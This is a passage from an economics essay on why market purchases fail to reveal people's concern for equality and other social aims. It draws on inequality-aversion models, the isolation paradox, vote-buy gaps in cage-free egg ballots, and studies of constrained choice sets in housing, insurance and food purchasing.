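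The two economies can differ in whether people are content with the outcome. Heidhues and Riedel describe two people who each value the other's well-being at nine-tenths of their own. One owns everything and the other has nothing to exchange, so they don't trade, just as two selfish people wouldn't. Their utilities are 1.59 and 1.43, and would rise to 1.73 and 1.60 if the owner gave the other person a twentieth of her goods. Such a gift would leave a record outside the market, though it would not show whether she would support a compulsory scheme.

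How often people's preferences are separable is an empirical question that can't be settled by either theorem. Dufwenberg and colleagues call the requirement "quite strong", and Heidhues and Riedel point out that most conceivable preferences about other people fail it, but that purely selfish preferences are just as special. An economist who assumes shoppers are selfish because they look selfish is therefore also making a strong assumption, and cannot confirm it from their purchases.

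### Fair in the laboratory, selfish in the market

Economists have good evidence that many people care about fairness. Much of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) brought together experiments in which 71% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money and fewer than 4% offered less than a fifth. Responders often rejected low offers. In one Indonesian experiment the sum equalled three months' income, and most offers still fell between 40% and 50%.

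Fehr and Schmidt explained these results by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes, in particular outcomes in which they do worse than others. With several goods, their formula becomes

U_i = m_i − a × (average amount by which others are ahead of her) − b × (average amount by which she is ahead of others),

where b is at least zero, no larger than a, and less than 1. Two other well-known models use the same ingredients. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels assume that a person dislikes any gap between herself and the average. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin assume that she values the total well-being of the group and, in addition, that of its worst-off member. As Dufwenberg and colleagues show, all three models are separable. A person's own purchases enter only through m_i, so the people who reject unfair offers in these models would be indistinguishable from selfish people in a supermarket.

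The Fehr–Schmidt formula concerns how a person's own position compares with others', unlike the shopper's utility in the tax example. Under the formula, someone with $5 whose two neighbours have $10 and $20 would be no happier if each neighbour had $15, because they would still be ahead of her by the same average amount. An egalitarian in the sense used here would prefer the neighbours to be equal. Such egalitarian preferences can also be separable, so the theorem covers both kinds of preferences.

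Fehr and Schmidt also tried to explain why the same people who share evenly in ultimatum games accept very unequal outcomes in markets. Alvin Roth and colleagues had run a game in four countries in which nine proposers competed for one responder. Each proposer offered the responder a share. The responder could accept only the highest offer, and the losing proposers got nothing. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting everything in all four countries.

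Suppose the sum is $10 and one of the proposers has a = 2 and b = 0.6. She dislikes being ahead so much that she would split the money evenly in an ultimatum game. In the market game, the best offer so far is $6. If she lets it stand, the responder gets $6, a rival gets $4 and she gets nothing, so her utility is −2.2. If she offers a cent more and wins, she gets almost $4 and her utility is about 1.4. She dislikes being ahead of the eight losers, but if she didn't win, another proposer would be ahead of them. She also does better by outbidding at any other price below $10, so the bidding stops only when the responder has all the money. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens for every permitted value of a and b.

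Unlike the shopper, the proposer affects what other people get through her bid. But no bid available to her produces equality, so her bids cannot show that she wants it. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a variation that would let her choose equality. The winning proposer could cancel the deal after seeing the result, leaving everyone with nothing. A strongly inequality-averse proposer would cancel a very uneven deal, so the responder might choose an offer of $5 over a higher one that was more likely to be cancelled. Fehr and Schmidt predict that the same preferences would produce very different behaviour, only because one player could now prevent an unequal outcome.

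Schmidt (2009) argues in *Social Preferences and Competition* that social preferences are irrelevant to market outcomes only if preferences are separable and contracts are complete, meaning that the contracts specify everything that matters about the exchange. An employment contract cannot specify how hard someone will try, which helps to explain why concern for fairness is easier to observe at work than in shops. In field experiments that Schmidt reviews, workers produced significantly less after an employer paid them less than promised. Their response shows that they care how their employer treats them, but it is poor evidence about whether they want a different tax system or a different kind of firm.

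### When the concern does show

Purchases do respond to other people's circumstances when preferences are not separable. Schmidt gives the example of expensive cars and jewellery, whose value to a buyer may depend on what her neighbours own. An egalitarian's preferences could also be non-separable. If she enjoys restaurant meals less when people are sleeping in the street outside, she may eat out less as homelessness rises. An analyst who compared her spending in years with more and less homelessness might detect her concern, but would have to distinguish it from a dislike of walking past people in distress.

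A concern for equality would also show in market behaviour if it were strong enough to make a rich person want less for herself. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this could happen if b were above 1, since she would then throw away a dollar to reduce her lead over others by a dollar. She would not want to spend all her income, so the market equilibrium would no longer match that of selfish people. Fehr and Schmidt think such preferences very implausible. Most egalitarians would presumably rather give the dollar to someone than destroy it.

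The theorem is also about consumers, who do not vote on what firms do. Dufwenberg and colleagues mention a company with one large shareholder and many small ones who together own a majority of the shares. If the small shareholders envy the large one, they might vote against maximising profits, at little cost to themselves. As with the tax, voting lets people express a preference about distribution that they cannot express through purchases.

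Public goods, such as a park that everyone can use, are another important exception. Heidhues and Riedel consider a selfish person who contributes to one until the last dollar gives her exactly a dollar's worth of benefit. If she comes to care about her neighbours, giving slightly more leaves her almost no worse off but benefits all of them. She will therefore contribute more, and a spiteful person would contribute less. But an analyst can't infer concern for others from the size of her contribution without already knowing how much she wants the park for herself.

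Uncertainty can expose social preferences too. A farmer may hate falling behind her neighbour, who does well in wet years and badly in dry ones. She then gives up some income in dry years to have more in wet ones, when he would otherwise be far ahead, whereas a selfish farmer would plan her savings and insurance only around her own needs. Heidhues and Riedel prove that people with such preferences generally do not behave as if selfish under uncertainty. Schmidt applies the idea to investors who buy whatever their friends are buying so that they won't be left behind. Their portfolios would reveal a concern about relative wealth, although an observer could easily mistake it for a belief that their friends are well informed.

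This exception requires that other people's fortunes change how much a person values extra consumption of her own. They don't in the tax example. If the state of the world s has probability π_s, the shopper's expected utility is

Σ π_s √(x_s y_s) − β Σ π_s × (inequality in state s).

Her own plans affect only the first sum, so she buys the same insurance whatever β is. Choices under uncertainty can show that a person compares herself with her neighbours, but not that she has a more impartial concern about inequality.

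Ethical purchasing seems to offer more direct evidence, but that evidence is still ambiguous. Suppose a shop sells ordinary coffee for $8 and, for $10, a similar bag whose growers receive a guaranteed price. A customer who buys the second bag can affect what other people have, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold, and her choice shows that she values something about the bag at $2 or more. She may want the growers to earn more, but she may also want to avoid feeling responsible for low pay, or expect better coffee. Her purchase doesn't show whether she would vote for a law guaranteeing the price to all growers. Someone who buys the $8 bag may still support that law, but doubt that the extra money reaches the growers or not have $2 to spare.

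Relational equality is even further from what these models describe. Preferences in the theorem are about who consumes what and who could have afforded what. A servant who earns as much as a clerk but has to use the back door has the same bundle and budget as the clerk, so no preference defined on these things can express an objection to his treatment. If we added how people treat one another to the things a consumer cares about, the easy half of the theorem would apply again. As long as other people's standing did not alter how she ranked her own bundles, she would buy the same things whether or not her society treated people as equals.

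### The value of a wilderness nobody visits

Environmental economists met the same problem decades earlier. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), John Krutilla observed that some people value the mere existence of a remote wilderness, even if they would hate to go there. Economists now call this existence value. They can estimate what a park is worth to visitors from the time and money those visitors spend travelling to it, but a person who never visits spends nothing on getting there. Existence value adds a term to her utility without changing what she buys, much like the inequality term in the tax example.

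The main way to measure existence value is contingent valuation, a survey that describes a programme and asks people what they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a given cost. The method became controversial after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because damages could depend on what the coast was worth to people who would never see it. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that careful surveys could produce estimates reliable enough to be a starting point for courts. It recommended asking people to vote on a programme with a stated cost and reminding them what else they could do with the money.

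The econometrician Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) rejected contingent valuation in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012). He argued that people overstate what they would pay, that they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and that their answers often hardly change with the size of the benefit. In his view, many respondents invent their answers on the spot. Richard Carson defended contingent valuation in the same journal issue as a practical alternative when there are no prices. He pointed out that leaving existence value out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to setting it at zero.

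Carson's point is a good reason to ask people, but it doesn't show that their answers are accurate. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical with actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35, with a few much larger exaggerations. Even the median overstatement could change a close vote. If the shopper overstated by that much when she said she would accept a tax of up to $18, her true limit would be about $13, and she would vote against the $14 tax. Overstatement may depend on whether people think their answers matter. In a field experiment, Christian Vossler and colleagues (2012) found that truthful answers were possible when participants believed they had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

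Hausman's complaint about the size of the benefit suggests a check for surveys about inequality. If the same $14 tax reduced inequality by 40 instead of 20, the shopper would support it whenever β was above 0.125. If anyone's β lies between 0.125 and 0.25, more people should vote for the larger reduction. If researchers put the two versions to similar groups and find the same support, respondents may be expressing general approval of equality, or of taxing the rich, without weighing how much the tax would reduce inequality.

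## Aims that no one can pursue alone

A shopper with separable preferences buys food and clothes as if she did not care about inequality, and her purchases do not change anyone else's income. A gift does help someone else. Even so, the people of a town may all want a cause funded but give it nothing, then vote for a rule that makes everyone pay.

### The isolation paradox

Suppose 1,000 people would all like to see a fund for homeless families grow. A contribution costs its giver 1 and is worth 0.01 to each of the 1,000, including the giver. Anyone who contributes therefore loses 0.99 whatever the others do, so nobody gives. If a rule requires everyone to contribute, each person pays 1 and gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. That leaves everyone 9 better off, so they would all vote for the rule.

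In general, if a contribution costs c and is worth b to each of N people, a person keeps her money when b < c and supports the rule when Nb > c. With c = 1 and N = 1,000, she does both for any b between 0.001 and 1. An analyst who knows only that she gave nothing can conclude that b is below 1, but the whole scheme could be worth nothing to her or nearly 1,000 times what it would cost her.

Sen and the economist Stephen Marglin worked this out in the early 1960s, while debating how much to save for later generations. In a 1961 article, Sen imagined a man who would not save a unit of consumption for people living after his death, but might do so if another man offered to save one too. Marglin argued in 1963 that someone who would invest nothing for posterity alone could gladly sign an agreement committing everyone to invest, because he would get the satisfaction of everyone's investment while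 contributing only his own share. Milton Friedman, who was not an egalitarian, applied the same reasoning to poverty in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Poverty distressed him and he was glad to see it relieved, whoever paid, so he might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did. He thought this could justify government action.

The paradox doesn't settle what a government should do about saving, since one can accept that people would vote for a joint sacrifice and still reject a particular policy economists have derived from it. Marglin and Sen suspected that market interest rates, which reflect what people save on their own, led governments to discount future benefits too heavily. But Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, built a model with the same kind of concern for later generations and found that the market rate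 was still the right one for judging public projects.

A gift also doesn't prove that the giver cares more than her neighbours. In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Hammond considers players who act as if their own choice affected what others will do, though they don't believe it does. Such people can sustain cooperation even though each would do better by not contributing. If one of the 1,000 people reasons this way, she may give while a neighbour who cares just as much about the homeless does not.

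### When assurance is enough

Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished the isolation paradox from what he called the assurance problem, in which people are willing to contribute if they expect others to. Suppose that each of the 1,000 also feels uncomfortable about not giving when others do. This discomfort rises in proportion to the number of other givers and reaches 2 when all 999 others give.

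| What the others do | She gives | She doesn't give (isolation paradox) | She doesn't give (assurance game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| All 999 others give | 9 | 9.99 | 7.99 |

When the discomfort is included, she prefers to give if at least 495 others do. It is then stable for everyone to give, but also for nobody to give. A town stuck with nobody giving has an empty fund, just like a town in the isolation paradox.

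The two towns need different remedies. In the assurance game, credible news that most people are about to give would be enough, without any enforcement afterwards. In the isolation paradox, the same news changes nothing, because a person does best by keeping her money while others give. Organisers could try a pledge that takes effect only if all 1,000 people sign, which would make every signature decisive, but one eccentric could then block the scheme by refusing to sign. If they required only 900 signatures, anyone who expected 950 others to sign would be better off not signing.

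According to *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), game theorists have usually modelled public goods as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The paper also draws on Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts. A hunter who expects the others to stay has good reason to stay too. People who want to found a cooperative may face a prisoner's dilemma or the hunters' problem, and the fact that nobody has founded one doesn't show which.

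### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks that shopping and voting differ in what they express as well as in their effects. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them wanted to hike there and many would have enjoyed the resort, yet almost all opposed building it. Sagoff concludes that people have preferences as consumers, about what they want for themselves, and make judgments as citizens, about what the community should do. In his view, an economist who prices these judgments as if they were wants makes a category mistake.

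A single ordering can explain the students' answers, however. Suppose a student ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

valley stays wild ≻ resort exists and I ski there ≻ resort exists and I stay at home.

The student would oppose the resort but buy a lift ticket if Disney built it anyway. Marglin had already considered the idea that the "economic man" and the citizen are in effect two people. He offered his account of joint saving as an alternative, in which one consistent set of preferences produces both kinds of behaviour. To show that the student has two preference orderings, we would have to see her reverse her ranking of the same two outcomes. For example, she might approve the resort when an interviewer treats her as a customer and reject it when he treats her as a voter, even though her answer decides the matter both times.

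The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood suggests that something like this does happen. He told Modern Farmer, in *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013), that a shopper thinks about saving money while a voter has an "ethical hat on". He also offered a different explanation, comparing buying cheap eggs to skipping the gym. A person who skips the gym has one ideal, fails to live up to it, and might welcome a law that removed the temptation.

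Sagoff's distinction between wants and judgments still holds despite the reply about orderings. A student who thinks the resort would be wrong has reasons that other people can challenge, and she may not think it any less wrong if Disney offers her $500. Her ordering shows that she puts the wild valley first, but neither it nor a ballot paper shows whether she regards this as a matter of taste (a demand) or as something the public is owed (a claim).

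### Shared practices, exit and voice

In the example of the fund, one person's contribution achieves a little of what everyone wants. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that some values, such as fraternity among citizens, are not available in small private amounts, because people can express them only through shared practices. If a town provides school meals to every child as a right, children eat together on the same terms. A rich parent who pays for a poor child's lunch feeds the child as well as the town would, but she also makes them donor and recipient, a relationship she may have wanted to avoid.

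A larger private gift might bring the fund closer to its target but take the town further from equal standing. The parent may even have refused to sponsor a lunch because her egalitarian aim is so strong. An economist can still represent her choices with a single preference ordering by treating "lunch as a right" and "lunch as charity" as different outcomes, as with Sen's last apple. Anderson's point is also limited, because people can create shared practices in clubs, churches and communes without waiting for the state. Values of this kind may therefore be partly visible in what people do.

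In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways that organisations learn something is wrong. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Exit shows up in sales figures, but it requires an available alternative, and the people in charge learn very little from it about what the leaver wanted. Someone who speaks can ask for an arrangement that exists nowhere. Hirschman also noticed that exit can silence voice. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public school loses its most persistent critics, and those parents still have to live in a town whose other children attend a poor school.

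Voice is therefore better than exit for learning about missing institutions, but it brings back the isolation paradox. A parent who campaigns for a better school gives up her own evenings, while the improvement benefits every family. If she stays silent, she may be satisfied or afraid to speak first, or she may expect her effort to make no difference.

McPherson's *On Schelling, Hirschman, and Sen* describes the three economists as finding the abstract "economic man" an obstacle to understanding society. Their complaint has some force against the idea of a single preference ordering. An ordering that can include skiing, protest, fraternity and complaint can fit almost any behaviour, so its fit is not much evidence for it. We need a version that makes predictions about people who both shop and vote.

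### What people buy and what they ban

Economists call the difference between how people vote and what they buy the vote-buy gap, and the best measurements of it come from eggs. Shops sell eggs from caged and uncaged hens side by side, and several American states have held ballots on banning cages. This evidence can show that people's purchases understate their support for a collective rule on animal welfare, but not that purchases also understate support for rules that promote equality.

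The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that 63% of California voters supported a ban on small cages in 2008, when only 5% to 10% of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate from supermarket data that cage-free white eggs cost about $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a premium of 56%. In 2018, California passed a stricter measure, Proposition 12, which banned all sales of eggs from caged hens. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matches the votes in 18,837 precincts to egg sales in local shops. On average, 62% voted yes and 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free, a gap of 47 percentage points.

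Massachusetts passed a similar law in 2016 with 77% of the vote, as Woolley (2026) notes in the doctoral dissertation *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*. Even if half the eggs sold there had been cage-free, the vote would have exceeded the market share by 27 points. The pattern extends beyond animal welfare. In 1976, 64% of Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

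Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a single utility function. A consumer loses λ for every dozen eggs from caged hens that anyone buys, including herself. If ordinary eggs cost p₁ and cage-free eggs p₂, she buys cage-free when λ is at least p₂ − p₁. A ban would also change what the N₁ other buyers of ordinary eggs do, so she supports it when

λ > (p₂ − p₁) / (1 + N₁).

In 2018, cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen than ordinary eggs. A shopper who cares only about the price and the number of caged dozens sold will buy cage-free eggs if avoiding one caged dozen is worth at least $1.37 to her. If 1,000 other people each buy a dozen ordinary eggs, a ban would cost her the same $1.37 but replace all of their eggs as well as hers, so she will vote for it if avoiding each caged dozen is worth about a seventh of a cent to her. People whose values fall between these two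 amounts can consistently vote for the ban while buying ordinary eggs, which contributes to the gap between votes and purchases.

In a state with millions of egg buyers, the second threshold is practically zero, so everyone who minds cages at all should vote yes. The 62% would then measure how many people care, but not how much. The gap was wider in precincts where cage-free eggs carried a higher premium, which fits the model. But this is a weak test, because a higher premium reduces purchases of cage-free eggs, and so widens the gap, whatever people's reasons for voting.

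Woolley tries to measure how much voters cared. He estimates from shop data that the median consumer would pay about 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, which actually cost $1.06 more on average. He then examines how support for Proposition 12 changed with the amount it would cost local buyers of ordinary eggs. He concludes that the median voter valued the measure at about $20 a year, of which $17 was for the change in other people's eggs. Without a statistical correction, the data show no clear effect of cost on votes, perhaps because people who care more about hens also live where cage-free eggs cost more. Woolley corrects for this by using differences in which products retail chains stock, so his result depends on the assumption that stocking decisions affect votes only through prices.

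All these comparisons are between votes and egg purchases, but some voters don't buy eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, therefore observed the same people buying and voting, with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with ordinary eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cookie with ordinary eggs, and if the ban passed they had to choose again. In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of those who had just chosen the cookie with ordinary eggs voted to ban it.

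Better labels reduced the gap, but Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the vote for the ban was still 15 to 20 points above the market share of cage-free snacks when participants had clear information about the eggs in each cookie. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before a ban bought none after it. Their votes were genuine choices, but voting for the ban did not commit them to paying for cage-free cookies.

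Another result counts against the explanation Vukina and colleagues prefer. Some groups had roughly five members and others roughly fifty. A ban in a larger group changes more purchases, so under their model it should attract more support from people who buy ordinary eggs. But the gap was wider in the small groups. Other studies also give the model only partial support. Swedish consumers in one survey were no keener to ban genetically modified food than to avoid it themselves, which makes sense if they worried mainly about what they ate. But a similar survey about battery cages, where the public-good argument should apply, also found no significant difference.

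### Cheap votes

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky would not treat the egg ballots as evidence of what voters were willing to pay. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), they argue that a shopper gets what she chooses, while a voter in a large election almost certainly doesn't change the result. Suppose a measure would leave a voter $100 worse off after counting everything she gains from it, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Voting yes costs her an expected hundredth of a cent. If siding with kindness is worth more than that to her, she votes yes, even though she would reject the measure if the decision were hers alone. Her vote is expressive, like cheering for a team.

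Woolley acknowledges that his calculation assumes people get nothing from the act of voting yes, and that if they do, the $17 is an upper limit. He thinks this problem is smaller than in a survey because voting takes time and thought and the result is binding. But he also finds that about 95% of those who voted for governor went on to vote on Proposition 12, and he takes this as a sign that answering one more question took almost no extra effort.

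The theory predicts that people will vote more generously as their chance of deciding the result falls. In the cookie experiment, this chance varied widely with group size. If each other member votes yes with a probability of 80%, a member of a group of five has about a 15% chance of breaking a tie, while in a group of 51 the chance is less than one in 500,000. The gap was wider in the small groups, which is evidence against both expressive voting and the public-good explanation.

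Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) had people vote on giving their own money to charity and found that they were not more generous when their votes mattered less. Many approved the donation if they expected others to approve it, which looks more like an assurance game. Timothy Feddersen and colleagues (2009), however, found that voters moved towards the option they considered ethical as their votes became less likely to decide the result. Expressive voting probably occurs, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of a 47-point gap. It is still a good reason not to infer a dollar value from a yes vote.

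### Pay and redistribution

There seems to be no equally good comparison of votes and private choices for pay or redistribution. Such a comparison would be harder to make, because shops seldom sell products that differ only in what the workers earned. The beneficiaries can also vote, unlike the hens that gain from a ban on cages, so a majority for a higher minimum wage may include many people who simply expect a raise.

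The closest case is a survey by Norwood, Glynn Tonsor and Lusk that covered hunger as well as animal welfare. People can respond to hunger privately by giving to a food bank, or publicly by supporting government food assistance. Lusk reports in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* that most of the more than 3,500 respondents chose some combination of public and private action, while close to 20% would vote for a law but donate nothing. The choices were hypothetical, so these respondents, unlike the cookie buyers, did not have to pay.

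The isolation paradox is about people who would pay their share if everyone else had to. Some respondents roughly fit this description, explaining that they thought taxes more practical than charity. But in *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the Agricultural and Applied Economics Association, Norwood says that most of those who would vote but not give seemed to want someone else to pay. Such people would support a tax on others but oppose one that included them. To tell the two groups apart, a survey has to state what respondents themselves would owe under the law.

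Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) ran an experiment on voting over redistribution to study why poor people sometimes vote against it. If expressive voting were the reason, people's financial interests should influence their votes less when those votes are less likely to affect the outcome. They found no such effect. This makes it harder to dismiss votes on redistribution as costless gestures, but the experiment did not compare the votes with what the same people would give away on their own.

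Researchers could adapt the cookie experiment to do this. Participants would choose between ordinary coffee and a more expensive bag that guaranteed its growers a higher price, then vote on whether to remove the ordinary bag from sale for their whole group. The growers would have no vote. If the ordinary bag were removed, everyone who still wanted coffee would have to buy the more expensive one.

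## Narrower menus and thinner records among disadvantaged people

Everyone in the cookie experiment chose from the same snacks at the same prices, and the researchers recorded every choice. Outside a laboratory, analysts often have to guess what options people had, and some people leave far fewer records than others. An analyst may think a poor family turned down an option it never had, or may have no data on the family at all.

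### Mistaking a constraint for a taste

Suppose a city has ordinary neighbourhoods, A, and neighbourhoods with better schools, B. Among both rich and poor families, 60% would choose B if they could. Every rich family can live in B, so 60% of them do. Landlords in B turn away three-quarters of poor families regardless of their preferences, so only 25% × 60% = 15% of poor families live there.

An analyst who assumes that everyone could have lived in either place will conclude that 60% of rich families prefer B, but only 15% of poor ones do. She can express this supposed difference in taste in dollars with the logit formula from the tram forecast, where the logarithm of the ratio between two options' shares equals the difference between their scores. The difference in scores is ln(60/40) = 0.41 for rich families and ln(15/85) = −1.73 for poor ones, a gap of 2.14. If each $100 of monthly rent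 lowers a score by 0.5, the gap is worth $428 a month. She might then advise the city that a programme isn't worthwhile because poor families dislike B too much, even though opening B to them would raise the share living there from 15% to 60%.

She can't discover her error from the poor families' choices. If a share s of them have B on their menu, a share p prefer it, and menus and preferences are unrelated, she observes only the share living in B, which is sp. A figure of 15% fits s = 25% and p = 60%, but it also fits s = 100% and p = 15%, or s = 15% and p = 100%. Evidence about menus would narrow the possibilities. If she learned that at least 40% of poor families could have rented in B, then at least 25% of poor families must have turned it down, since only 15% live there. At most 75% could then prefer B, even if menus and preferences were related.

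In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) show what an analyst can learn from people's choices by knowing only the smallest number of options anyone had. Suppose there are five options and everyone had at least three. Each person must then have chosen one of her best three, because she would choose her fourth favourite only if the top three were all missing, which would leave her just two options. In general, with n options and menus of at least k, the choice is one of the best n − k + 1. If k = n, the choice is her favourite, as in ordinary revealed preference. If k = 1, she might have chosen her least favourite option because it was the only one she had.

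These facts limit how common each kind of preference can be. If 20% of people choose an option when k = 3, at least 20% must rank it among their top three. The method allows menus to depend on preferences in any way, so the analyst doesn't need a theory of how people got their options.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 American households buying car insurance. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a repair bill that the customer pays before the insurer pays. The company offered five, from $100 to $1,000, with lower premiums for higher deductibles. The $200 deductible is almost never the best of the five, but 15.2% of households chose it.

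Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 cut each household's premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. Suppose this amount is $8. The first increase adds $100 to the household's cost if it has a claim, so it saves money on average if the chance of a claim is below 8%. The second adds only $50, so it saves money on average if the chance is below 16%. A household whose chance of a claim is below 16% therefore does better with $250 than with $200, and any other household does better with $100 than with $200. Reasonable levels of risk aversion hardly change this. But if a sales agent never mentioned the $250 deductible, a household could sensibly choose $200.

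The researchers assumed that every household had at least three of the five options, and concluded that the choices of at least 76% of households could be explained only if their menus lacked at least one option. Allowing for limited menus also changed the estimates of people's risk aversion. Cohen and Einav's earlier study of Israeli car insurance, which assumed full menus, implied that someone with average risk aversion would pay $267 more than the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. With limited menus, the American data were consistent with this amount being as low as $62 or as high as $307.

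The insurance customers were not especially poor, and the puzzling $200 choice was about twice as common among households with high credit-based insurance scores (20.9%) as among those with low scores (10.1%). The data are therefore good evidence that menus can be narrower than they look, but not that they are narrowest for poor people. The data also don't show whether no agent offered an option or the customer overlooked it.

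An analyst who observes the same person choosing many times can sometimes work out what was on her menu. If a shopper would buy a cereal on a fifth of her trips when it was available, the chance of her never buying it in 30 trips is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, prove that, under certain conditions, three or more choices from an unchanging menu are enough to recover both menus and preferences. In American data on cereal purchases, they found that menus varied a great deal between households and that ignoring this variation distorted estimates of how shoppers respond to prices.

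One of Aguiar and Kashaev's conditions is that people sometimes choose each of their options. They acknowledge that an option nobody chooses may be missing from every menu or may always be worse than another option, and they exclude both cases. Excluding them makes sense for cereal, but if poor families never live in B, the analyst wants to know whether they could. Families also move too rarely to supply 30 observations.

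### Help with finding a home

In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) report a housing experiment around Seattle that came close to making B available. They worked with low-income families who had a child under 15 and had applied for housing vouchers, which paid an average of $1,540 a month towards rent. Families could use the vouchers in many neighbourhoods, including "high-opportunity" ones, where children from poor families had gone on to earn the most as adults. The researchers put about a third of the area's census tracts in this category.

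Half of the families, selected at random, received the usual briefing about vouchers. The others could also get help from a "navigator", who spent an average of about six hours with each family. Navigators helped families to prepare applications and explain bad credit histories, contacted landlords, and sometimes paid deposits and fees. Of the families offered a navigator, 53.2% moved to a high-opportunity neighbourhood, compared with 15.4% of the others.

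The researchers then ran a second trial to find out which part of the programme mattered. Information and money for moving, worth about $1,090 to a family that moved to a high-opportunity area, raised the share of such moves by 8.9 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding limited help with the search brought the increase to 13.8 points, and the full service brought it to 40.8.

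Under economic models that explain where people live by their tastes and budgets, the 15.4% would suggest that most poor families strongly prefer other neighbourhoods. Earlier researchers had drawn this conclusion from such models. A defender of the models could reply that many families were almost indifferent, so a little help was enough to move them to high-opportunity areas, but then the money alone should have moved many of them too. In a follow-up survey, 64.2% of the families offered navigators were "very satisfied" with their neighbourhood, compared with 45.5% of the other group. Three years after the first move, 58.6% of those offered navigators lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4% of the others.

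This is strong evidence against reading the 15.4% as a preference, but the 53.2% isn't a pure measure of preference either. Navigators helped only with moves to high-opportunity areas, which made those areas easier to reach than others. Some families might have preferred a third kind of neighbourhood if someone had helped them search there. Staying for three years is some evidence of preference, but it is weaker evidence than a fresh choice would be, because moving again is expensive and tiring.

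The programme may also have changed what families wanted. In interviews, 31% of those who had used it to reach high-opportunity areas said it had made them more motivated to move there, often because the move now seemed possible. In the second trial, families mentioned this about equally often whichever version of the programme they received, so increased motivation can't easily explain why the full service worked so much better. Some of the 47% who had a navigator but did not move to a high-opportunity area may have wanted to live elsewhere, while others may have met obstacles that the navigator couldn't remove.

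The families were choosing where to bring up their own children. A mother's move for a better school does not show whether she wants the city to change its zoning laws so that other poor families can follow her. If many followed, rents, classes and neighbours would change, and Bergman and colleagues say their results may not hold at that scale.

### Access to healthy food

Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019), in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, found that local shops explain very little of why poor Americans buy less healthy food than rich ones. They used purchase records from a panel of about 61,000 households a year to test the popular explanation that many poor Americans live in "food deserts", areas where few shops sell healthy food at reasonable prices. If food deserts explained the gap, poor people's groceries would reflect a narrow menu, as voucher holders'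 housing does.

The study covered 6,721 supermarket openings in the United States between 2004 and 2016. Households living near a new supermarket hardly changed how healthily they ate, and differences in access to supermarkets could account for no more than about 1.5% of the nutritional gap between rich and poor. Access made little difference because even households in postal districts without a supermarket travelled to supermarkets for 85% of their groceries. The new shops mostly took customers from other supermarkets. People who moved to places where others ate more healthily didn't change their diets much either, at least in the first few years.

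The researchers then used a model of grocery demand to simulate giving the poorest quarter of households the same products, at the same prices, as the richest quarter. This removed about 9% of the gap, or between 7% and 12% in other versions of the model. They attribute the rest to demand.

"Demand" in the model covers much more than taste, so the model doesn't show that poor people simply prefer unhealthy food. Demand includes everything that would still make households buy different things if they faced the same products and prices, such as education, knowledge about nutrition and any effect of income on spending. The researchers also count unmeasured qualities of the food as demand, though they describe these as a mixture of supply and demand. And two households in the same shop have different menus if one has $60 to spend and the other $200. Equal prices give them equal access to each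 item, but the poorer household can't afford many of the baskets that the richer one can.

In another simulation, Allcott and colleagues estimate that a subsidy for healthy food, available only to the poorest quarter of households, could make their groceries as healthy as those of the richest quarter. It would cost about $11 billion a year, or roughly $350 per eligible household. They say the estimate relies on many assumptions, but if a subsidy of this size could close the gap, the gap can hardly reflect a fixed dislike of healthy food.

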